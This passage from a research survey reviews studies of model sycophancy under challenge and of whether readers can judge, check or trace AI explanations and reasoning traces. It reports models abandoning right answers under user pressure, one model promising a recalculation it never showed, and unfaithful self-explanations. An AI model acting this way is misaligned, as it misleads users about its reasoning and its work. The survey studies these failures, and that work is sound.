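*e*(1 − *w*) / (*e*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)) after a firm reply.

A single rate for how often a model changes its answer can't give both *w* and *r*. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, therefore separate justified corrections from unjustified changes. They challenged four models' answers to 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, and found that some models abandoned right answers while others kept them. The models' accuracy before the challenge didn't explain the difference.

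The most useful measurements come from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), which tested eleven commercial models, though not all on every task. For one task, the researchers wrote a small program that updates two counters each round, and asked models whether the first counter would be above or below a given number after a certain number of rounds. Because there were only two possible answers, a model that changed its answer always either corrected an error or introduced one.

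In one version, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a full derivation, presented as the model's own earlier reply. Some derivations were correct, and others contained an error in one round that led to a wrong conclusion. The table combines the researchers' rates with an assumption that 20% of answers are wrong, and includes the invented example for comparison.

| | Wrong answers abandoned | Right answers abandoned | Chance of error after a retreat | Chance of error after a firm reply |
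|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 40% | 20% | 33% | 16% |
| "Are you sure?" | 38% | 4% | 70% | 14% |
| "I don't think your answer is right." | 57% | 6% | 70% | 10% |

When Sonnet 4.6 abandons an answer, that is a strong sign the answer was wrong, mainly because the model so rarely abandons a right one. A firm reply is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. The model still defends 62% of its wrong answers after being asked "Are you sure?", so a reviewer who accepts every firm reply will accept most of the errors.

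These rates come from about 20 variants of one arithmetic task, which the model could redo from scratch. A question about drug interactions or employment law may not involve a calculation it can redo. Sonnet 4.6 also has a successor, Sonnet 5, which was used in other parts of the study.

When the small models in Hu and Qu's experiment changed an answer, the change was a far weaker sign that the first answer was wrong. Asked to double-check, they changed 10.3% of their right answers and corrected 7.6% of their wrong ones. If 20% of first answers were wrong, and the models never replaced one wrong answer with another, about 16% of the changed answers would have been wrong at first. Because 16% is below 20%, a change would be slight evidence that the first answer was right. The true figure is probably higher than 16%, because the 7.6% excludes wrong answers that changed to different wrong answers.

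A model that never changes its answer when questioned is no more helpful. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, changed its first verdict in only 2 of Huang and Zhang's 24,000 trials on moral questions. Those questions have no agreed right answers, and the researchers didn't test Astra on the arithmetic task. But if Astra changes its answers to factual questions just as rarely, the reviewer will learn almost nothing by questioning it.

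### How to word the challenge

Reviewers often have their own answer in mind, and mentioning it can spoil the test. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model in Huang and Zhang's study, retreated from wrong answers more often than from right ones, by 17.5 percentage points, when the user only asked "Are you sure?" When the user claimed to be fairly confident of the opposite answer, the model retreated more often from right answers, by 16.5 points.

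Supplying an argument is even riskier. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,052 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it an argument for a wrong option. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned the fewest correct answers (17.5%) and Llama-3.1-8B the most (97.3%), while GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. The researchers had switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may have made them easier to mislead. They challenged only correct answers, so their results don't show how often a good argument would correct a wrong one.

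A reviewer who has two conflicting answers can reduce the pressure on the model to agree by presenting both at once. Kim and Khashabi found that models were more likely to endorse a rival answer when a user raised it as an objection than when the models had to compare both answers side by side. Casually worded objections were more persuasive than formal ones, even when the casual ones gave little or no justification. Only experiments with human reviewers can show whether people would phrase their doubts neutrally without a script.

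### Signs of real checking

A reply's text can help a reviewer judge whether the model has checked anything. Without pushback, 15% of Sonnet 4.6's replies to the counter problems showed calculations. Under four of the six polite challenges, this rose to between 70% and 91%, and at least 84.6% of the replies with calculations reached the right answer. Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any work. When the user expressed confidence in the opposite answer, it switched to that answer in 98% of the replies that showed no calculation.

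In one conversation, Haiku was asked whether a counter would be above or below 93.5 after 54 rounds. It first answered "below", giving a final value of 93. The true value was 87, so the answer was right although the value was wrong. The user then claimed to be fairly confident that the answer was "above". Haiku replied that it would recalculate carefully from the beginning, but it showed no calculation and gave a new value of 94. A reviewer who couldn't do the calculation could still see that the promised recalculation was missing.

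Even when a model shows its calculations, they may stop before the answer. Huang and Zhang found that when models reworked a problem from scratch, the rounds they wrote out were correct in over 98% of replies. The mistakes were in the final values, which the models stated after they stopped writing out rounds. A non-expert may be able to spot such a jump from the last written step to the conclusion without being able to verify the steps.

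A specific admission of error is better evidence than a general one. In 39% of sampled replies about the faulty derivations, Sonnet 4.6 identified the round with the error or gave that round's correct value, and all the replies that did so reached the right answer. Haiku 4.5 did neither in any of its sampled replies.

Asking for a full justification can also make a later challenge less effective. When asked "Are you sure?", Sonnet 4.6 corrected wrong answers about 41 percentage points less often if it had given a faulty derivation than if it had given only a final value. This figure adjusts for changes the model made without any challenge, and the difference was similar on a fresh set of programs. A reviewer might therefore do better to challenge the answer before asking for the working, although nobody has tested that order with real users.

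## Experiments in which people only read the explanation

To tell whether questioning an AI helps, we need to know how well people judge its answers from the explanation alone. Most experiments with readers measure how often they accept right and wrong answers, which is evidence about support rather than faithfulness. In a few, readers rate the explanations, and even fewer use explanations that the researchers knew to be unfaithful.

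### Early studies

The worry that explanations persuade more than they inform predates chatbots. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) studied people who made decisions with help from narrower AI systems. According to *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann et al., 2026), explanations led these people to accept more of the AI's wrong recommendations without improving how well the person and AI performed together.

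In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested deliberately unfaithful explanations. They asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants then saw predictions presented as an AI's and could change their answers. Half the participants saw only the predictions, and the other half also saw an explanation of each one. The researchers had made up the predictions, half of them wrong, and had ChatGPT write each explanation around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

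Participants in both groups changed their minds in only about 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. Those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, but only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and the study found no statistically significant differences between the groups in trust or in how often people changed their minds.

Some of the explanations praised the singer's delivery, although the researchers had told participants that the AI knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. Nobody remarked on this contradiction. Spotting it took no knowledge of music or AI, so the lack of comments is a discouraging sign for readers' ability to notice unfaithfulness. But only 23 people commented on the explanations at all, and because no group read faithful explanations, the study can't show whether readers could tell them from unfaithful ones.

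Si and colleagues (2024) studied fact-checking with a language model's help and used their conclusion as their title, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out that this study had only 16 participants per condition, and report a much larger experiment of their own.

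### Explanations, sources and the wish to ask more

Kim and colleagues recruited 308 American adults in August 2024. Each participant had help from a fictional AI called Theta in answering eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses in advance with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, both running GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced.

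Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each response had an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither. The researchers had picked these features after watching 16 people think aloud while they questioned ChatGPT. All the explanations were post-hoc, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
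|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions tended to look more plausible than the right ones, so the differences in discrimination between rows are more informative than the values themselves.

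Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and the difference between those two effects was statistically significant. When a response had both an explanation and sources, participants accepted wrong answers almost as often as when it had neither, so the explanation seems to have cancelled most of the sources' effect on wrong answers.

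Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When participants did open one, they accepted 82% of right answers but also 63% of wrong ones, a discrimination of about 19 points, even though the links were real and mostly accurate. When they left the sources closed, they accepted 75% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, a discrimination of −1. Opening a source may not account for all of this difference, since people who open links may also be more careful in other ways.

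Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one of Theta's explanations had more than two-thirds of South America's population living in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Readers could catch this with rough arithmetic, since 213 million is about half of 430 million. Participants still accepted 70% of the answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent ones. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so part of the gap could come from the three questions involved.

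Participants could also write down a follow-up question, though they knew the study wouldn't show them a reply.

| Theta's response | Wrote a question, right answer | Wrote a question, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 71.4% | 65.3% |
| With explanation | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| With sources | 34.4% | 47.1% |
| With both | 12.7% | 25.6% |

Some of this fall is harmless, because an explanation already answers the "why?" that people would ask after a bare answer. But an explanation on its own reduced participants' wish to ask further questions by about the same amount whether the answer was right or wrong. With sources, participants were more likely to ask about the wrong answers. A chatbot that always explains itself may therefore keep many people from questioning it at all, even when its answer is wrong.

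### Five kinds of response to the same problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared the kinds of text that chatbot users commonly see. The 2025 model DeepSeek-R1 had answered problems from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The researchers recruited secondary-school graduates, who knew some science but generally not enough to solve the problems.

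Each participant judged eight answers, four of them right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups also saw, respectively, R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace by GPT-4o-mini, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments.

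| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Accuracy | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% | 40.9% |

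"False trust" is the researchers' term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong. If *R* is the percentage of right answers accepted and *W* the percentage of wrong ones, and there are equally many of each, false trust is *W* / (*R* + *W*). For the trace, this is 54 / (75 + 54), or 41.9%. (Some of the paper's other figures differ by about a point, apparently because its analyses leave out slightly different participants.)

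The table doesn't support the abstract's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with showing the answer alone, adding the trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The trace also matched the arguments for and against on accuracy and discrimination.

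Palod and colleagues also state that traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but the group that saw no explanation had the highest false trust. They attribute this to the group's limited knowledge of the subject, although the other groups came from the same population and did better. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers than they did with no explanation, and the increase was just 4 points.

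Readers did accept more answers overall when they saw the trace (64.5%) than when they saw the arguments for and against (57.3%, the same share as with the answer alone). If 90% of the AI's answers were right and readers behaved in the same way, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the arguments. But they would accept fewer of the mistakes with the arguments, which matters more if a mistake is dangerous.

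The arguments against an answer may also have made readers more cautious in general rather than helping them find errors. In the paper's printed example, the AI's answer is right, and the argument against it lists mistakes someone might make in the calculation, such as forgetting to halve the result. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell whether the AI made any of these mistakes.

These comparisons are imprecise. With 25 people per condition, each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgements. Discrimination was 15 points higher with arguments for and against than with the answer alone, but if those judgements are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −5 to 34 points. A study would need about 90 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Discrimination was nearly the same with the trace as with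 arguments for and against, but the true difference could be almost 19 points in either direction.

The choice of problems adds to the uncertainty. Everyone judged the same four problems plus four drawn at random, so half of the judgements about wrong answers concern only two problems. One unusually persuasive mistake could have shifted the results considerably.

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. The cases where they said they couldn't best match the position of a non-expert reviewer, and accuracy in those cases was 46.7% with the answer alone, 51.2% with an argument for it, 56.7% with arguments on both sides, 57.0% with the summary and 58.9% with the trace. False trust was also lowest with the trace. These differences may be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that laypeople need arguments on both sides more than they need the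 trace. Even with the trace, participants judged only about six in ten answers correctly, compared with the five in ten expected from guessing.

### What ratings of explanations miss

Developers often ask people how helpful or convincing they find an explanation, because that is easier than testing the decisions people make with it. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. DeepSeek-V3 had written the arguments without seeing R1's reasoning, so any match with how R1 reached the answer was a coincidence. The traces did come from R1, though they may not have been faithful. Participants were judging how well the text explained the answer, and probably couldn't judge whether it described how R1 reached that answer.

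When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers that came with it, compared with 36% when they called it unhelpful. The published percentages imply that 45% of the answers with "helpful" traces were wrong, compared with 56% of those with "unhelpful" ones. A helpful rating was therefore a weak sign that an answer was correct, but it was much more strongly associated with participants accepting the answer. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

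*Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing whether readers recognise faithfulness. When participants could compare several responses, faithfulness affected how much they trusted each one. When they saw one response at a time, they trusted unfaithful explanations as much as faithful ones, as Palod and colleagues also note. Chatbot users normally see one response and have nothing to compare it with unless they ask again.

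In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025), Feustel, Rach and colleagues asked 9 AI experts and 11 laypeople to rate answers to users' questions about a separate program, which predicted loan approvals or diabetes risk. The raters compared answers filled in from templates with answers by an OpenAI model, which the paper gives as GPT-4.1 in one place and GPT-4o in another. Both models are now outdated. Since the answers described how the program had reached its prediction, the ratings of their accuracy are closer to ratings of faithfulness than of support.

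Both groups found the model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful than the templates. For accuracy, experts rated the templates 4.5 out of 5 and the model's answers 3.8, while laypeople rated the templates 3.6 and the model's answers 3.8. The difference in laypeople's ratings was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.42), so it is safer to conclude that only the experts saw a difference in accuracy. The abstract nevertheless presents the results as a reversal, with laypeople finding the model more accurate.

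The gap was largest for answers about which facts had most influenced the prediction. The model sometimes misread the direction of the bars in a chart, and experts scored its answers 2.35 and the templates 4.55. Laypeople scored the model's answers 3.3 and the templates 3.9, and still preferred the model's version overall. They had the same information on screen as the experts, so having the means to check an explanation was not enough. These scores are noisy, though, since even the three most consistent raters in each group barely agreed with one another about accuracy.

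Lukassen and colleagues directly tested whether well-rated explanations improve decisions, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of human non-experts. They collected 2,730 judgements from the models about a program that forecast a household's weekly electricity use. The same two models had written the explanations, following a method whose output had received high quality ratings in earlier work.

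In one experiment, the models estimated how far off each forecast was. They chose the right category 45.0% of the time without an explanation, 47.9% with one, and 45.8% with an explanation written for a different week. None of these differences was significant. Confidence rose slightly with either explanation, so the presence of an explanation seems to have affected confidence more than its content did.

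Another experiment corrupted the program's input, so that winter weeks appeared to follow low consumption and summer weeks high consumption. The models flagged 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanations, but only 15% when they did. The explanations accurately described how each input had influenced the forecast, but left out that the inputs made no sense for the season.

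Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would do worse because fluent writing sways them more. This is a guess, and language models' behavior is poor evidence of how people read. Still, the experiment shows why high ratings for an explanation cannot replace a test of what readers do with it.

### Whether readers can check for themselves

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) suggests a reason for these mixed results. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the reader verify the AI's answer. If checking an account of the AI's reasoning is as hard as solving the problem, the account doesn't help the reader decide.

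Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They treat checking as a choice in which people weigh the effort against the benefits. Across five studies, 731 participants worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check. Mazes suit this argument well because anyone can see whether a marked route hits a wall, whereas a layperson has no comparable way to check a claim about prostaglandins.

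Palod and colleagues paid participants $3 for about 20 minutes, or 15 cents a minute, plus 25 cents for each correct answer. A participant who guessed had a 50% chance of being right, so a perfect check would add an average of 12.5 cents per answer. For someone who valued their time at the base rate, checking was worthwhile only if it took less than 50 seconds. Few people could check a page of integral calculus that fast, so skimming for signs of competence would be a sensible use of their time.

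The same argument would explain why sources helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment and explanations didn't. If an explanation gave Brazil's population, the reader could check that number only against others in the text. A link let the reader look it up, but participants who opened one spent about twice as long on the question.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) removed most of that effort. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites with help from Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model from 2024. The model gave a verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents that participants could open on the same page with one click. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, and another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty. Instead of an explanation, the comparison group got only a restatement of the verdict and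 the percentage.

All but three participants opened at least some of the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants chose to use 73% of the model's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, a discrimination of 38 points. Discrimination was 37 points without an explanation, 37 with an explanation of the verdict and 39 with an explanation of the uncertainty, and these differences weren't significant. So explanations didn't noticeably increase over-reliance here, but they didn't help people catch mistakes either.

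The explanations may have saved participants some reading. In the group without explanations, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups, which did about as well. Some participants described the explanations as useful summaries of the evidence, and some said they noticed errors when an explanation didn't match the evidence.

Every group had the evidence, so the experiment didn't test whether the evidence caused the high discrimination. The result also isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues', because the claims were different, the percentages gave a further clue, and participants who didn't use a verdict only had to say that it needed more research, not that it was wrong.

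The researchers had also chosen the documents, told participants to regard them as reasonably reliable, and removed the names of the sources. Participants complained about the missing names and tried to judge from a document's style how much to trust it. Some took statistics as a sign of credibility, although nothing on the screen showed where the numbers came from.

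## Experiments in which people check the reasoning step by step

Participants in Warren and colleagues' experiment noticed some errors by comparing an explanation with the evidence beside it, but the experiment mainly measured how they responded to the verdict. A reader can reject a wrong answer without finding anything wrong in the reasoning, or accept a right answer despite faulty reasoning. Other researchers have therefore asked people about the reasoning itself.

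These experiments have used three tasks. Suppose a chatbot works out in eight steps how much paint a room needs. One task is to look for a faulty step, such as one that counts only three walls, which tests whether readers can judge whether the steps support the answer. Another is to say which earlier step led the model to add an extra tin. The third is to predict how much paint the model would recommend if the room had another window. The last two tasks test whether people can tell from the text how the model works, which is closer to judging faithfulness.

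### Finding a faulty step

For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 American crowdworkers. Each saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a chain of reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, wrote the reasoning. The researchers left some explanations intact and planted one error in each of the others. The error was a missing step that mattered to the verdict, a step that contradicted an earlier one, or a plausible detail that was in neither the picture nor the description.

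When asked whether an explanation contained a factual or logical error, 69.0% of readers said yes if the reasoning contradicted itself and 66.3% if it included an invented detail, but only 39.4% if a step was missing. Readers also reported errors in 15.5% of intact explanations, so removing a step raised the rate by about 24 points.

A missing step is hard to notice because the text contains nothing to point to, and AI models given the same task also did worst at detecting omissions. But people leave out obvious steps when they explain things to each other, so some readers may have noticed the gap and not counted it as an error. A follow-up question would be a natural way to reveal a missing step, but a reader who hasn't noticed the gap has little reason to ask.

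Omissions also seem to be common. Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 look for errors in explanations by six models, and omissions were the most frequent kind. They report that omissions accounted for 56% to 68% of the explanations. That is hard to reconcile with the overall error rate of about 23% they give for GPT-5.2, so the range may be a share of the errors instead.

Readers saw either a right verdict or a wrong one, as judged by the labels that came with the scenarios.

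| Reasoning | Error reported, right verdict | Error reported, wrong verdict | Trust (1–7), right verdict | Trust (1–7), wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

Readers reported more errors when the verdict was wrong, but they did so for intact explanations too. With a right verdict, they reported errors in contradictory reasoning 51 points more often than in intact reasoning, and with a wrong verdict, 55 points more often. For missing steps the differences were 27 and 21 points. A wrong verdict therefore made people more suspicious of the reasoning without making them much better at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning. (On a moral question, though, a reader might reasonably see an error in any argument for the wrong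 verdict.)

Readers trusted the model more when it invented a detail but reached the right verdict (3.02) than when it reasoned without a planted error but reached the wrong one (1.97). Across all the explanations, the correlation between agreeing with the verdict and trusting the model was 0.82. Participants always rated trust immediately after agreement, which may have strengthened the correlation. Park and colleagues also caution that their results don't show that agreement makes people pay less attention.

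Most people have their own view of whether someone in a picture is behaving badly, so they can sensibly trust a system less after it reaches a bad verdict. The man who asked about ibuprofen can't use disagreement with the answer as a reason to look harder at the explanation, because he has no view of his own about drug interactions.

Readers also reported errors less often when the wording was more confident. They reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident phrases such as "without doubt". These rates seem to include the intact explanations, so confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as some detections. It had almost no effect on trust.

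### Whether people prefer the formats that help them

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether the format of the reasoning affects how well people check it. The researchers recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes and showed them solutions to arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and factual questions by GPT-5, a model from August 2025. They kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, then planted one error each in some of the explanations.

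| Format | Preferred overall | Error reported in intact reasoning | Faulty step located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Reasoning behind the most common of five answers | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Sub-questions answered in order | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

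Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that best support checking. The plan format received the most votes, but participants found the faulty step far less often with it than with plain step-by-step reasoning. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

The evidence about preferences is weaker. Overall, participants preferred the plan format to plain reasoning by 13 votes to 11. Asked which format made errors easiest to detect, they most often chose plain reasoning, which worked best. For locating errors, they most often chose sub-questions, which came second. Their opinions about checking therefore matched the results better than their overall preferences did.

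The false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because each participant judged each format once in this task and only some of those judgements concerned intact reasoning. The rates of 7.7% and 20.8% are consistent with 2 errors in 26 judgements and 5 in 24, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Unlike chatbot users, participants read the same problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without, so they could find a mistake by comparing versions. For the factual questions, the researchers planted errors in only the sub-question and template formats, so the formats weren't all tested in the same way.

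### Interactive and graphical displays

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave readers controls for moving through the reasoning. They randomly assigned undergraduates to one of four displays of solutions to school mathematics problems and analysed results from 125 of the students. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model since replaced by newer ones, generated the displays from solutions whose errors the researchers already knew.

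One group read the reasoning as plain text. Another read the text one step at a time, with coloured numbers and a summary of the problem. A third saw the reasoning as lines of simplified computer code, and a fourth as a diagram with lines between the quantities. Students in the last three groups could go forwards and backwards through the steps, but nobody could ask the model a question.

| Display | Explanations judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per explanation |
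|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Simplified code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten explanations each student saw were wrong, so a student who marked all ten as wrong without reading them would have scored 90%, more than any group's average. The scores in the first column may therefore partly reflect students' readiness to call an explanation wrong. The 19-point difference between the diagram and plain text in identifying the faulty step is better evidence that the diagram helped, because suspicion alone isn't enough to find the step. With only one correct explanation per student, the study can hardly show whether diagrams also lead students to reject correct explanations.

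The paper also gives the same test result (*H* = 13.12, *p* = 0.004) for accuracy, identifying the faulty step and time, which is very unlikely to be right. In separate comparisons, all three interactive displays still did better than plain text on the first two measures, and there were no significant differences in time. Each interactive display also changed several things at once, so the study can't separate the effect of the controls from that of the colours, the summary or the layout.

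Zhou and colleagues chose students who could have solved the problems themselves, and defend this choice by comparing them to programmers who review someone else's code. A non-expert reviewer, however, could follow every line of a diagram without knowing whether the links were real.

*GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that diagrams can also make judgements worse. GPT-5.4 wrote reasons for an answer and arranged them in a map, with lines showing which statements supported or opposed others. The researchers compared the effects of maps and text on 204 participants doing verbal and visual reasoning tasks.

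The maps improved trust calibration on verbal tasks, meaning that people's trust in the AI better matched whether it was right. The improvement was larger on harder questions and among people who scored higher on analytical thinking. On visual tasks, the maps made calibration worse. Yet participants found the maps more demanding and less satisfying on verbal tasks, and more engaging and helpful on visual ones.

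The students in Zhou and colleagues' study were most satisfied with the diagram and also did best with it, so preference and performance don't always conflict. But Wang and colleagues' results give developers a good reason to test a display on the kind of task people will use it for.

A map also doesn't show how the model reached its answer. In Wang and colleagues' system, GPT-5.4 built each map from a question and an answer it already had, so the map was a post-hoc explanation.

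### Tracing the influence of one step on another

A reasoning trace might seem better for this purpose, because the model writes it before the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace influenced later ones. (This Levy is not the philosopher who criticised Goldman's tests for experts.)

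The researchers used reasoning traces from two 2025 open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, on 15 school mathematics problems. To find which sentences influenced a later one, they deleted one earlier sentence from the trace, kept everything else, and had the model write the later sentence again. If the new version meant something different, the deleted sentence had influenced the original.

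Let *q* be the problem, *s*₁ to *s*ₜ₋₁ the sentences written so far, and *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) the sentence the model writes next. Sentence *s*꜀ influences sentence *s*ₜ if

*M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) and *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ without *s*꜀)

differ in meaning. The researchers removed randomness from the models' choice of words, so that only the deletion could cause a difference. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences, and the researchers used only pairs that it rated as clearly different or clearly alike. They checked 200 sentences by hand and agreed with its judgement every time.

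They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 questions each. Every question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target changed when that sentence was missing.

Participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Someone who knew the answers to about 5% of the questions and guessed the rest would do equally well. The best participant scored 48%. People who had a scientific background, used AI more often, or were familiar with reasoning traces did no better than others. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

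On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, so they weren't simply guessing. But that sentence was right in only 40% of cases. (The abstract says 42%, which isn't possible with 25 questions.) Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen3's, which was worse than guessing. They seem to have formed similar ideas of how the reasoning worked, and those ideas were often wrong.

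One question shows why. The model has to find the total distance James runs if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence says that each sprint is 60 metres. Of the four options, the right answer is a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. When the researchers deleted that remark, the model began to consider what to find first instead of repeating the length of a sprint. Another option looks like the obvious source because it restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

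In another problem, a model works out the cost of 16 glasses and then writes, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this question depended on an earlier calculation of the discounted price. It actually depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight on to state the total cost. An ordinary reader would have no reason to expect this filler to affect whether the model checked its work.

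The sprint question also shows that the test can miss some real influences, including some that participants had in mind. The original problem and the restatement both give the length of a sprint, so the model could still get it from the problem after the deletion. Deleting one copy of repeated information may change nothing, even if the model uses both copies.

The test also measured influence on the next sentence, not on the final answer. The remark about breaking the problem down may have changed the order in which the model wrote things without changing the total. Someone who failed this test might still correctly identify the facts and calculations that the answer depended on. The result gives more reason to doubt that a trace is a sentence-by-sentence record of how the model worked than to doubt that people can use it to find a wrong number.

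Even with these limits, the near-chance score matters for probing, because a reviewer has to choose which sentence of a trace to ask about and will naturally choose one that seems to have led to the conclusion. Levy and colleagues' results suggest that even educated readers who understand the subject are poor at judging which sentences influenced the model.

### Predicting what the model will answer next

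A reader can learn how a model behaves without tracing the influence of every sentence. If an AI says a whale is a fish because it lives in the sea, a reader might predict that it will also call a dolphin a fish. Researchers can test an explanation by asking people to predict the model's answer to a related question, with and without the explanation. The explanation's contribution is *P* − *P*₀, where *P* is the share of correct predictions with the explanation and *P*₀ is the share without it.

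The comparison with predictions made without the explanation is essential, because people can often predict a model's answer from their own knowledge. For example, someone who knows that a capable model usually gets simple sums right can predict its answer to 20 + 30. The choice of questions also matters, because even a faithful explanation can't improve the predictions if the answers are obvious or the explanation has no bearing on them.

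In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations helped other AI models predict what a model would say. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers also helped people make these predictions.

These results are compatible with the near-chance score because the tasks require different knowledge. To predict an answer, a reader needs a rule that roughly fits the model's behaviour, such as "it treats animals that live in the sea as fish". To pass Levy and colleagues' test, a reader has to know how the wording of a trace would change if one sentence were missing. In the same way, a person can predict a colleague's decisions from her stated principles without knowing what she was thinking when she made each decision. The baselines also differ, since Levy and colleagues compared readers with random guessing, while a prediction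 study compares readers who have seen the explanation with people who haven't.

But an explanation can improve predictions without being faithful. A reader who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's false explanation that it added by carrying the 1 would expect it to get the next easy sum right, and would probably be correct. The reader would mispredict only the sums where carrying and the model's real method give different answers, and might not know which sums those are.

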